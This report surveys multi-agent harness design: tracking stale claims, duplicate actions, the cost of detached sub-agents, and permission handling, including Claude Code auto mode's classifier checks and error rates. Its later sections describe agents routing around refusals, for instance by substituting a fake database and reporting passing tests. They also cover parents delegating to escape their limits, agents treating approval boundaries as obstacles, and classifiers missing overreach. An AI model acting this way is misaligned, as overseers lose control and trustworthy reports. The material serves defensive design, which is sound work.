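Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, tie each claim to the tested module and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Suppose A tested the `upload` module, which imports `login`, which imports `settings`. Their tool computes a hash for `settings` from its files. The hash for `login` combines its own files with the hash of `settings`, and the hash for `upload` includes the hash of `login`. If B changes `settings`, all three hashes change and A's claim becomes outdated. If B changes only `documentation`,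 the hash for `upload` stays the same, so the claim remains valid. Tiwari and colleagues prove that this method marks exactly the right claims as outdated, provided the tool has found all the dependencies.

They compared the three methods on five public repositories by picking four modules at random and treating them as edited.

| What the claim is tied to | Claims to check again | Outdated claims missed |
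| :- | :- | :- |
| The whole repository | 100% | None |
| The tested module only | 2.1% to 57.1% | 23% to 68% |
| The module and its dependencies | 7.9% to 81.9% | None |

The saving depends on the project. FastAPI has 195 modules, many of them separate examples, so a random edit affects few claims. Gin has seven modules, and four edits touch more than half of them. These tests didn't use a model, so they show that the method finds outdated claims, but not that a parent would do better work with it. For most languages, the tool searches the source code for import statements, so it can miss dependencies that arise only when the program runs.

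Even checking for changes file by file can be too coarse. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, built test projects in which 96 behaviours depended on values in shared tables. After an update, a check by file marked about 88 of them as suspect, though the update had affected only about 17. Their system records the individual table entry behind each claim. If an entry has changed but the agent can't get the new value, the system marks the claim "unprovable" rather than "affected" or "unaffected". The agent then withdraws the claim but keeps the last version that worked, instead of guessing a replacement or deleting code that may be fine.

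In all seven test projects, a smaller model judged old claims better with these records than with ordinary notes. A larger model made no mistakes with the records, but it often made none without them either. Each model worked alone across several sessions, and Hsu and colleagues didn't test agents working at the same time.

Once a harness knows which reads and writes depend on each other, it can also alert the agent whose work is at risk. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested two agents on a live server cluster. The first was replacing a faulty software image on several services. The second copied the settings of one of those services to a new test deployment before the repair, so it copied the faulty image too. Both reported success. When the researchers repeated the case with their system, the second agent received a notice with the changed setting and its new value. It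 corrected that setting and kept the rest of its work. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after the change, compared with about 29 seconds when the system made the agent start again.

They tested ten such pairs of tasks, each built to produce a conflict, with ten trials per method.

| Method | Result | Speed compared with one agent after the other |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No coordination | 13% of trials correct | About 1.5 times as fast |
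| Locks on everything an agent reads or writes | Far more trials correct | 1.04 times as fast |
| Restart after any conflict | Far more trials correct | 0.93 times as fast |
| Notice to the affected agent | Within about 5% of one agent after the other | 1.4 times as fast |

The agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials, although they ran on an inexpensive model. The parents in Async-RBench did far worse, but these agents had an easier job because the notice told them what had changed. The two agents were also peers with their own tasks, and Lyu and colleagues exclude a parent's own sub-agents from their definition of a correct run, so their results don't show how well a parent would respond to such notices.

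### Identifiers for reports and actions

Version stamps don't help with duplicates, because a duplicate can be up to date. It may come from at-least-once delivery or from two sub-agents that did the same job. If the same message was delivered twice, the harness can detect the copy by comparing IDs. In one Async-RBench task, the repeated message had the same ID as the original, but the parent formally accepted it a second time. A harness that had recorded the ID could have dropped the copy before it reached the model.

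This doesn't work when two sub-agents report the same finding, since each report has its own ID. Giving the action an idempotency key is safer in that case, as with the emails to Adams and Baker. If both reports lead the parent to announce version 4.2, using the same key on both requests prevents a second announcement. Li tested the closest equivalent, in which the network delivered a single request twice. The agents got no error message, and duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes. That share fell to 7% when every service accepted keys, and to zero when the harness attached the keys itself. Those agents had no sub-agents, so the test didn't cover repeated reports.

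Keys also protect only actions that reach a service, so they don't stop a parent from rebuilding an app or rewriting a file because it mistook a duplicate result for a new one.

### Holding the final answer

The parent in the scheduling task failed because it could finish while a sub-agent still had the second set of plans. A harness can prevent this by keeping a list of required results and blocking the final answer until they have all arrived.

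*ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a rule of this kind into a system that answers difficult research questions. The parent can't use the tool for submitting an answer until two kinds of sub-agent have verified the answer: one that has worked on the question and one that only reviews. The parent or the harness must also have created a task to look for a different answer. If any of these conditions is unmet, the harness waits for unfinished work, by default for up to 300 seconds. If the work ends sooner without meeting the conditions, the harness starts the missing review or search. Once the time limit passes, the harness lets the parent answer anyway, so that one stuck sub-agent can't block the run forever.

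The system answered 82.6% of 830 questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the researchers removed the whole set of checks that includes this rule. The set also includes reviews during the search, so the drop doesn't show how much the waiting contributed.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the stopping rule, though it tested single agents. When the model signalled that it was done, 114 of 336 sessions ended correctly and eight stopped too early. When the harness controlled stopping, 164 ended correctly and none stopped too early. Most of the improvement came from sessions that had previously ended because the model omitted the required signal.

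If the parent has sub-agents, the list has to separate required results from optional ones. A release should wait for its tests, but perhaps not for a sub-agent that is trying to improve the changelog's wording. A required result also has to be current. Otherwise, the parent in the repository example could satisfy the rule with A's old test report. Holding the final answer wouldn't have helped in the database task, because the damage came at the start. The harness would have needed to block the first command that opened the database until someone had copied the log.

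## What detached execution does to speed, cost and quality

Async-RBench controls when each report arrives, so it can't measure how much time a parent saves by working while its sub-agents run. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, an October 2026 study from the AI company Cohere, recorded time, cost and quality in the same runs for teams made up of a parent and its sub-agents. With one set of instructions, detached teams finished in less than half the time of waiting teams but scored about 6 points lower. With another set, they were a fifth faster at the same quality, and in three further set-ups they saved almost no time.

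### The Cohere experiment

The 200 tasks come from the ProgramBench benchmark. In each task, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent may run the program but not take it apart, and it has no internet access. Hidden tests then score the copy. The original programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video, and the PHP interpreter.

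The parent decides how many sub-agents to start, up to five. They share one sandbox, and each receives only the assignment the parent wrote for it. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of strength and price, with three runs per set-up.

Blocking teams ran their sub-agents in the foreground, and asynchronous teams ran them detached. An asynchronous parent could call a tool to wait for the next report.

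According to the appendix, sub-agents also run in parallel when a blocking parent makes several calls in one turn, and the parent's instructions mention this. Both kinds of team can therefore run five sub-agents at once, so the study compares detached execution with parallel waiting. By the timing formulas given earlier, detaching can then save at most the time the parent spends on its own useful work.

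The researchers also varied the parent's instructions. The minimal version explained the tools and told the parent to delegate independent tasks. Under the detailed version, the parent had to work through planning, implementation and verification, use sub-agents in every stage, and collect all their reports before moving on. Three other versions each allowed sub-agents in only one stage.

A single Sol agent with minimal instructions scored 52.1 out of 100, taking 1.9 minutes and costing $0.24 per task. With detailed instructions, it scored 57.7, taking 2.5 minutes and costing $0.38. The table shows teams in which every agent was Sol.

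| Instructions | Score, waiting | Score, detached | Cost, waiting | Cost, detached | Minutes, waiting | Minutes, detached |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Minimal | 61.8 | 55.9 | $1.28 | $0.91 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Detailed, all stages | 63.1 | 63.2 | $2.29 | $2.55 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Sub-agents for planning only | 63.4 | 63.6 | $1.12 | $1.24 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Sub-agents for implementation only | 59.6 | 59.3 | $0.78 | $0.84 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
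| Sub-agents for verification only | 60.0 | 59.1 | $1.07 | $1.15 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

In the first two rows, the teams scored 4 to 10 points higher than a single agent with comparable instructions and cost three to seven times as much. With minimal instructions, blocking teams took 3.5 times as long as the single agent, and asynchronous teams took 1.4 times as long. With detailed instructions, blocking teams took 3.8 times as long and asynchronous teams 3.1 times.

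The single agent with detailed instructions scored higher than the detached team with minimal instructions, took about the same time, and cost less than half as much.

### Where the 6 points went

A blocking parent can't continue until its sub-agents report back, but an asynchronous parent has to decide when to wait. In the transcripts the researchers inspected, the asynchronous parent often acted on partial results or ended the task while sub-agents were still working. The parent in Async-RBench's scheduling task made the same mistake. Sub-agents accounted for 66% of the tokens in the blocking teams with minimal instructions, compared with 46% in the asynchronous ones.

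Overlap alone can at most halve the time, because *L* + *p* + *m* is never more than 2(max(*L*, *p*) + *m*). The blocking teams took 2.5 times as long as the detached teams, so part of the detached teams' speed probably came from skipped work. Some blocking parents may also have started their sub-agents one at a time, which would have lengthened their runs.

The loss was also mostly limited to all-Sol teams. Teams of Terra agents scored 48.6 when the parent waited and 48.4 when it didn't, and teams of Luna agents scored 39.1 and 39.0. A Sol parent with Luna sub-agents lost about one point. The all-Sol teams may have lost more because they gained more from sub-agents in the first place, almost 10 points when the parent waited, compared with 3 or 4 points for the Terra and Luna teams.

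Detailed instructions closed the gap. It's unclear how much the rule about collecting every report contributed, because the same instructions also changed how the parent divided, assigned and checked the work, and the researchers didn't test the rule alone. The rule is still worth including because it adds only one sentence to the instructions, and a harness could enforce it by holding back the final answer until the required reports have arrived.

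### Why a team can be slower than one agent

The teams did more total work than a single agent. A single Sol agent made about 20 tool calls per task, while the detached team with detailed instructions made 140, roughly six times as many as the single agent with comparable instructions. The team took three times as long as that agent, so running sub-agents in parallel offset only part of the delay from the extra calls. The parent also has to write the assignments and combine the results, and a stage ends only when its slowest sub-agent finishes.

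In the three single-stage versions, detaching changed the time by less than half a minute and added about 7% to 11% to the cost. The planning version shows how this can happen. A parent can't sensibly write the program before it knows what the program does, so it mostly explores further while it waits, as its instructions encouraged. The detached planning teams made 85 tool calls per task, compared with 71 for the teams that waited. The scores were practically the same.

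*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) found the same pattern in a different design. The parent agent, called the manager, works out how the parts of a project depend on each other and assigns only those whose prerequisites are complete. Each sub-agent works in its own Git worktree, tests its code and commits it. The manager then merges the commit and assigns the next part. The sub-agent that made the commit has to resolve any merge conflicts.

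They compared this system with a single agent on the same underlying harness. The manager had two sub-agents in PaperBench, where agents write the code to reproduce a research paper, and four in Commit0-Lite, the software-library benchmark from the STORM tests.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
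| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 30 | 35 | $3.3 | $6.5 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 42 | 51 | $1.1 | $2.6 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 20 | 24 | $2.8 | $4.7 |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 12 | 26 | $1.9 | $8.1 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 13 | 32 | $1.6 | $4.5 |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 15 | 23 | $2.5 | $7.3 |

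The asynchronous team scored higher in all six comparisons, but it was also slower and more expensive in each. Geng and Neubig attribute the slowness partly to integration, because the system merges and tests one change at a time, however many sub-agents are writing code. The two gains they highlight in their abstract, 25.6 and 14.7 points, are both from MiniMax 2.5. The other four gains range from 3.6 to 7.4 points.

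Doubling a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps didn't produce similar gains. Its score rose slightly at best and sometimes fell. Adding sub-agents also stopped helping fairly soon. Commit0-Lite scores improved when the number of sub-agents increased from two to four, but declined at eight.

A smaller test on eight of the libraries varied how much the manager checked. When the manager reviewed every round of work before merging, the team passed 60.2% of the tests in 61 minutes. When each sub-agent checked its own work, the team passed 55.1% in 37 minutes. Telling all the agents to hurry reduced the time to 32 minutes and the pass rate to 54.0%. Much of the time a team seems to waste may be spent checking work.

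Geng and Neubig recommend starting with a team rather than trying a single agent first, because doing both takes almost as long as the two runs combined. But their figures add the team's run to every single-agent attempt, including the successful ones. If the user can easily tell whether the first attempt worked, the team is needed only after failures. They also didn't test a team whose manager waited for the other agents to finish, so their results don't show how much of the team's performance comes from working asynchronously.

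### Which work repays delegation

Planning was the best use of sub-agents in the Cohere experiment. Using them only for planning gave the same score as using them in every stage, at half the cost. On ProgramBench, the hard part is finding out what the original program does, and several agents can probe different features at once. The parent then has the findings in one place when it writes the code.

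Planners can also run on a cheaper model. When a Sol parent waited for Luna planners, the team scored 60.1 at $0.40 per task, 2.4 points more than a single Sol agent for about two cents extra. In detached teams, replacing Sol planners with Luna ones kept 47.5% of the gain over a single agent for 13.9% of the added cost. Luna sub-agents that wrote code lowered the score to about 56, below that of a single Sol agent. Lu and colleagues had used a similar division of labor in their proof project.

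With sixteen Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less, though the researchers ran this set-up only once. Adding implementers and verifiers helped only up to the fourth.

The advantage of planning depends on the task. Commit0-Lite supplies the file layout and the tests, so there is less to discover, and in most set-ups the Cohere teams gained most on it by delegating implementation. The evidence is weak because the benchmark has only 16 tasks and Sol already solves most of them perfectly.

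A parent can also choose the wrong tasks to delegate, even when the work is of the right kind. Geng and Neubig's system passed 34.3% of the tests for one library in one run and 8.7% in another, while a single agent passed 17.4%. In the worse run, the manager never assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests depended on.

The Cohere researchers also gave the agents in detached teams a tool for messaging each other during a run, but it didn't raise scores. All-Sol teams' scores changed no more than noise would explain, and all-Luna teams lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. The harness rejected about half of the Luna sub-agents' messages, mostly because they were wrongly addressed. In the Sol teams with detailed instructions, 84% of messages went from a sub-agent to the parent, which would have received the report anyway. Instructions don't change during a ProgramBench run, so the test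 doesn't show how much messaging helps when a user changes the job halfway through.

### When one agent is enough

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models delegate at the right times. They used 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and making a presentation from them, and judged that 89 called for sub-agents and the other 77 didn't. Each of eight models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once with specialised sub-agents available.

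GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it. With sub-agents available, it cost $4.2 more per task and succeeded less often. Kimi K3 delegated in only 16.8% of the tasks that didn't call for it, but it also didn't delegate in half of the tasks where the researchers wanted sub-agents. With sub-agents available, its success rate rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.4 per task. No other model improved on both measures.

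These labels rest on the researchers' own view of good delegation, which favours parallel work and keeping exploration out of the parent's context. They also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their preferred delegation plan for each task. Its success rate on the tasks it delegated was about the same as a single agent's. On the tasks it solved, it needed fewer steps, by a measure meant to reflect parallel work. Their cost index is the single agent's cost divided by the sum of both costs, and it came to 0.236:

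(1 − 0.236) / 0.236 ≈ 3.2

Even near-perfect delegation therefore cost 3.2 times as much as a single agent, for a 13% reduction in steps.

The comparison is also noisy. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the setup with sub-agents did better than the single agent, but in 305 of them the parent had done the whole task itself.

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for a way to predict when more agents help. They studied 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Unlike the Cohere researchers, they gave teams and single agents the same computing budget.

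The best predictor of whether more agents would help was how well a single agent already did. If it succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents was unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect in 15 of the 16 combinations (94%) the researchers used to check it. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule and don't claim that it holds universally.

The effect of sub-agents also depends on the task. The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes two extremes. On financial analysis, a parent with sub-agents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. The team of agents assigned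 the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work.

The 45% threshold seems to conflict with the Cohere results, where a single Sol agent scored 57.7 and the team still gained more than 5 points. Budgets probably explain much of this. A team with a fixed budget has to use some of its tokens for coordination instead of the task, while the Cohere teams spent more. The benchmarks and scores also differ, and the newest models Kim and colleagues tested were from the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, so the exact 45% shouldn't be applied to late-2026 models. Checking how often one agent succeeds is still worthwhile before paying for a team.

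### How delegation can save money in a long session

Most of these experiments used short, separate tasks, so they understate one benefit of sub-agents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that even with caching, re-reading text already in the context accounted for up to 73% of the cost of long real-world sessions.

Suppose a job needs 40 tool calls. At the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens cost $0.22 to read from the cache and $5.50 to write to it. If the parent has 100,000 tokens in its context and does the job itself, re-reading them costs:

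40 × 100,000 × $0.22 / 1,000,000 = $0.88

A fresh sub-agent that starts with 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions costs about $0.07 to set up and $0.11 in re-reading. The text the job produces adds to the cost whichever agent does the work. Using the sub-agent saves about $0.70, but that saving disappears if it first has to read 50,000 tokens of files that the parent already had. The saving is also small when the parent is near the start of its session.

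Park and colleagues recalculated the cost of recorded benchmark runs as if each independent part of the work had received only the context it needed. This would have saved 2% of the cost in the shortest runs and 30% in the longest. They didn't run actual sub-agents, whose own instructions and reports would have added to the cost.

These savings come from the sub-agent's separate context window, so they apply in both modes. Detaching adds the cost of whatever the parent does while the sub-agent runs, which is worthwhile only if that work was needed.

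### A rule for choosing a mode

These studies and the timing formulas together support a fairly simple rule, based on four facts, for choosing between foreground and detached execution, though none of the studies tested such a rule.

| Fact | Reason to wait | Reason to detach |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Does the next step need the result? | Yes, and there is nothing else to do | No, the parent has other necessary work |
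| How long will the sub-agent run? | Seconds, or a minute or so | Many minutes, or long enough that the user will want to talk to the parent |
| Could the result overturn the parent's other work? | Probably, or the work is hard to undo | Unlikely, and redoing the work is cheap |
| Must a person answer questions? | Yes, and the person is there | No, or the person is away and other work can continue |

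Whether the parent has other useful work to do often settles the choice. If it has none, it should wait, because otherwise it will do unnecessary work that adds to the cost, as the Cohere planning teams show. The exception is a long run during which the user wants to keep talking to the parent. In an ordinary Claude Code session, waiting means ending the turn until the completion notification arrives.

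Detaching a short job gains little, because it can save no more than the job's running time. Detaching a 40-second search saves at most 40 seconds, and it adds the risk that the parent never uses the report.

The break-even calculation from the release example applies to the third fact. Since rework also costs money, a cautious user should stop well short of the break-even chance. Irreversible actions, such as publishing or sending an email, should wait for the result regardless of the odds.

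The parent should ask foreseeable questions before it starts the sub-agent and put the answers in the task message. If the job will need a person's judgment throughout, the parent should usually do it itself. If the sub-agent is likely to have only an occasional question, waiting for it lets the parent see the question as soon as it is returned, before building anything on a guess. If nobody is there to answer, detaching the sub-agent at least lets the rest of the work continue.

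In the release example, the security review takes nine minutes and the upgrade guide doesn't depend on it. The review is unlikely to change much in the guide, and the user has already said which code will be deleted. The parent should detach the review, write the guide, then wait for the report before publishing.

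## Permission requests from sub-agents that no one is watching

Harnesses let an agent read files without asking, but stop it before riskier actions, such as running an unfamiliar script, and ask a person to allow or refuse them. This only works if someone is there to answer. In the release example, suppose the detached test run needs a script that sets up a test database. It reaches the script at minute 2 of 12, and the person is in a meeting until minute 40. The parent agent is available, but the harness doesn't accept its approval in place of a person's.

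### Five ways to handle the request

| Design | At minute 2 | Test report arrives | Cost of the person's absence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Refuse automatically | The sub-agent continues without the database | By minute 12 | The database tests are missing |
| Show the request in the main session | The sub-agent waits for an answer | Minute 50 | 38 minutes of delay |
| Hold the task as "waiting" | The run pauses and the server stores the request | Minute 50 | 38 minutes of delay |
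| Approve in advance | The script runs | Minute 12 | Nobody looks at this particular script |
| Let a classifier decide | A second model allows or blocks the script | By minute 12 | Nobody corrects the classifier's mistakes at the time |

Devin uses **automatic refusal** for background sub-agents. According to Cognition, they keep any permissions the person has already granted in the session, and Devin denies everything else. The person can later resume the sub-agent in the foreground, where it can ask again. This prevents sub-agents from getting stuck, but a sub-agent's report may not mention what it had to leave out. The sub-agent may also look for another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to try alternatives after a refusal. Here, the sub-agent might replace the database with a crude imitation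 and report that the tests pass. The task message should therefore ask for a list of refused actions.

Since July 2026, Claude Code has **shown the request** in the main session with the name of the sub-agent. Pressing Esc refuses that one call and lets the sub-agent carry on. Codex worked similarly in May, and also let the person press `o` to open the sub-agent's own conversation before answering, which is useful because the person hasn't been following the work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The command `python setup_db.py` looks routine even if the sub-agent has just edited the script to use the live database. If Codex has no way to show a request, the action fails and the parent gets the error.

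LangChain **holds the task**. The parent sees the pending request when it checks the task and can tell the person about it, but it can't answer the request. The developer's application has to collect the person's answer and send it to the sub-agent's thread. The application could send the question to the person's phone, but a late answer can be risky too. If the parent changed the database settings at minute 20, the person who approves the script at minute 40 may be approving something other than what the sub-agent asked for. LangChain doesn't describe a check for this.

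**Approval in advance** works when someone can predict what the job needs. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow particular commands and choose `dontAsk` mode, which refuses anything that would otherwise prompt a request. Anthropic recommends this for automated pipelines. But a job's needs are difficult to predict. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose permissions from a description of the task. Claude Haiku withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, did so in 21%. Granting more permissions would let more tasks finish, but would also give agents risky access they don't need.

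People can also write such rules in terms of consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines rules that people without a software background set for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. One of their options is "ask", but if a detached sub-agent asks, no one is watching to answer.

### What a sub-agent inherits

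A Claude Code sub-agent normally runs in the main conversation's permission mode. Its definition can specify a different mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether Claude Code uses it.

| Mode of the main conversation | Effect of the mode in the sub-agent's definition |
| :- | :- |
| Bypass (no requests), accept edits, or auto | None; the sub-agent runs in the main conversation's mode |
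| Plan (research without editing) | The sub-agent stays in plan mode |
| Manual (ask before most actions) or `dontAsk` | Applies, unless it is bypass, or auto where auto mode isn't available |

A child agent shouldn't gain rights that its parent lacks, because the parent could then get around its own limits by delegating. Even without bad intent, a parent that isn't allowed to delete files could start a sub-agent that is, and ask it to delete them. Sub-agent definitions often come with a project, so a stranger's project could include a sub-agent that runs without any checks. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code has prevented the worst case by letting a sub-agent run in bypass mode only if the main conversation does. It also ignores the permission mode set in plugin definitions.

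In a Manual session, a sub-agent whose definition specifies "accept edits" can change files in the working directory without asking, even though its parent has to ask. People who rely on Manual mode should read a project's sub-agent definitions before using its sub-agents.

Inheritance can also remove a restriction. If someone sets Manual mode in the definition of a Claude Code sub-agent they don't quite trust, the setting has no effect in a session that runs in auto mode. A shorter list of tools is a more dependable restriction, because the main conversation's mode doesn't add tools to the list. In May 2026, Codex similarly reapplied the choices a person had made during the session, including `--yolo`, even when the sub-agent's own file set different defaults.

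A parent can redirect a Claude Code sub-agent, but no agent's message counts as a person's approval or changes a sub-agent's permissions. If the harness accepted the parent's approval, a permission request would establish only that two agents agreed. Both agents are trying to finish the same job, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how this puts an agent under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The parent may also misunderstand what the person wants. If the person said "get the database working", the parent could take that as consent to reset the database.

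### How one answer changes the whole session

Some answers to a permission request last longer than one call. When a person gives such an answer to a background sub-agent, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. Here is an invented case in Manual mode:

1. The test sub-agent asks to run `python setup_db.py`.
2. The person is in the middle of writing an email and chooses to allow all Python commands for the rest of the session.
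3. The database starts, and the tests finish normally.
4. An hour later, the parent writes a Python script to tidy up old invoices and runs it. The script deletes files that the person wanted to keep, and Claude Code doesn't ask first.

The grant covered far more than the one script and one sub-agent the person had in mind. It also applied to the parent, and a Python script can do almost anything the person's account can do, not just work on test databases. Similarly, Devin's background sub-agents inherit whatever the person has granted earlier in the session. It is safer to allow the single call or to write a rule for one exact command.

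Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than trust, so a harness shouldn't treat a series of "allow" clicks as a wish for permanent permission.

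### The three checks in auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier makes most permission decisions in place of the person. Anthropic launched it as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, though it suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command, until the session leaves auto mode. It then allows reading and most file edits inside the working directory. Most of what remains, including shell commands and network access, goes to the classifier.

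Anthropic's *permission modes* lists three points at which the classifier checks a sub-agent:

1. **At delegation**, it reviews the task description and can block the sub-agent from starting.
2. **At each action**, it applies the same rules as in the parent's session and can block the action.
3. **On return**, it reviews the sub-agent's work and report. It can't block the report, but Claude Code adds a security warning if the classifier finds a problem.

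Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the second check isn't enough. In the sub-agent's conversation, the parent's task message takes the place of a user's message. Suppose a person asks the parent to "clean up old branches", and the parent tells a sub-agent to delete 30 branches from the team's server. In the sub-agent's conversation, the deletion looks like something the user ordered. When the parent delegates the task, the classifier can still compare it with what the person wrote.

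The return check is for a sub-agent that started with a harmless task and then read something that changed its course. The sub-agent has already acted by the time the check runs, so the warning can only protect what the parent does next. A separate scan also checks the report's text before the parent reads it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's actions other than simple reads and searches. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, which could contain hostile text. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from, for instance whether an agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

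When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for permission. A detached sub-agent may then have to wait for an answer, though much less often than in Manual mode. In an unattended script, the action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

People can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the limit. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when a summary replaces older messages. I expect the limit could also fail in a sub-agent if the task message omits it, since the classifier may not have the full context there. Blocking the command with a deny rule in the settings avoids both problems.

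### Published error rates

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
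| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allows the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allows the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a team that makes 140 tool calls, like the larger detached teams in the Cohere experiment, would have a false alarm in roughly every second job. That is tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the task, and much better than making 140 permission requests.

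The 17% is the more worrying figure and also the least precise. It represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the person had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

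These figures describe the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added rules and context since. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither rate is an estimate for everyday use.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside. Of the other 720, the reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven, and only three end with a question to the user. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it is not a guarantee and cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox.

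### The case against tired reviewers

Anthropic argues that most people don't review permission requests attentively, so a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six compares better with them than with an attentive person. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do read some of what it shows them. The comparison is a little unfair, because most commands are routine and a plan invites changes, but a 97% approval rate still suggests that users review few requests carefully.

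*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Several detached sub-agents make both problems worse because they all send requests to one person who hasn't watched any of them work.

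Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

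| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Some of the testers' drop could come from differences between them, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

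Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

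### Where the comparison falls short

The testers were paid to complete a coding study in a disposable environment, with none of their own code at risk, so they had little reason to stop at a strange command. They would probably be more careful with their company's live database. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how someone worried about their own code would do, but it may be a fair one for someone answering the fortieth request from a sub-agent they had forgotten about. The 97% approval rate does come from real projects.

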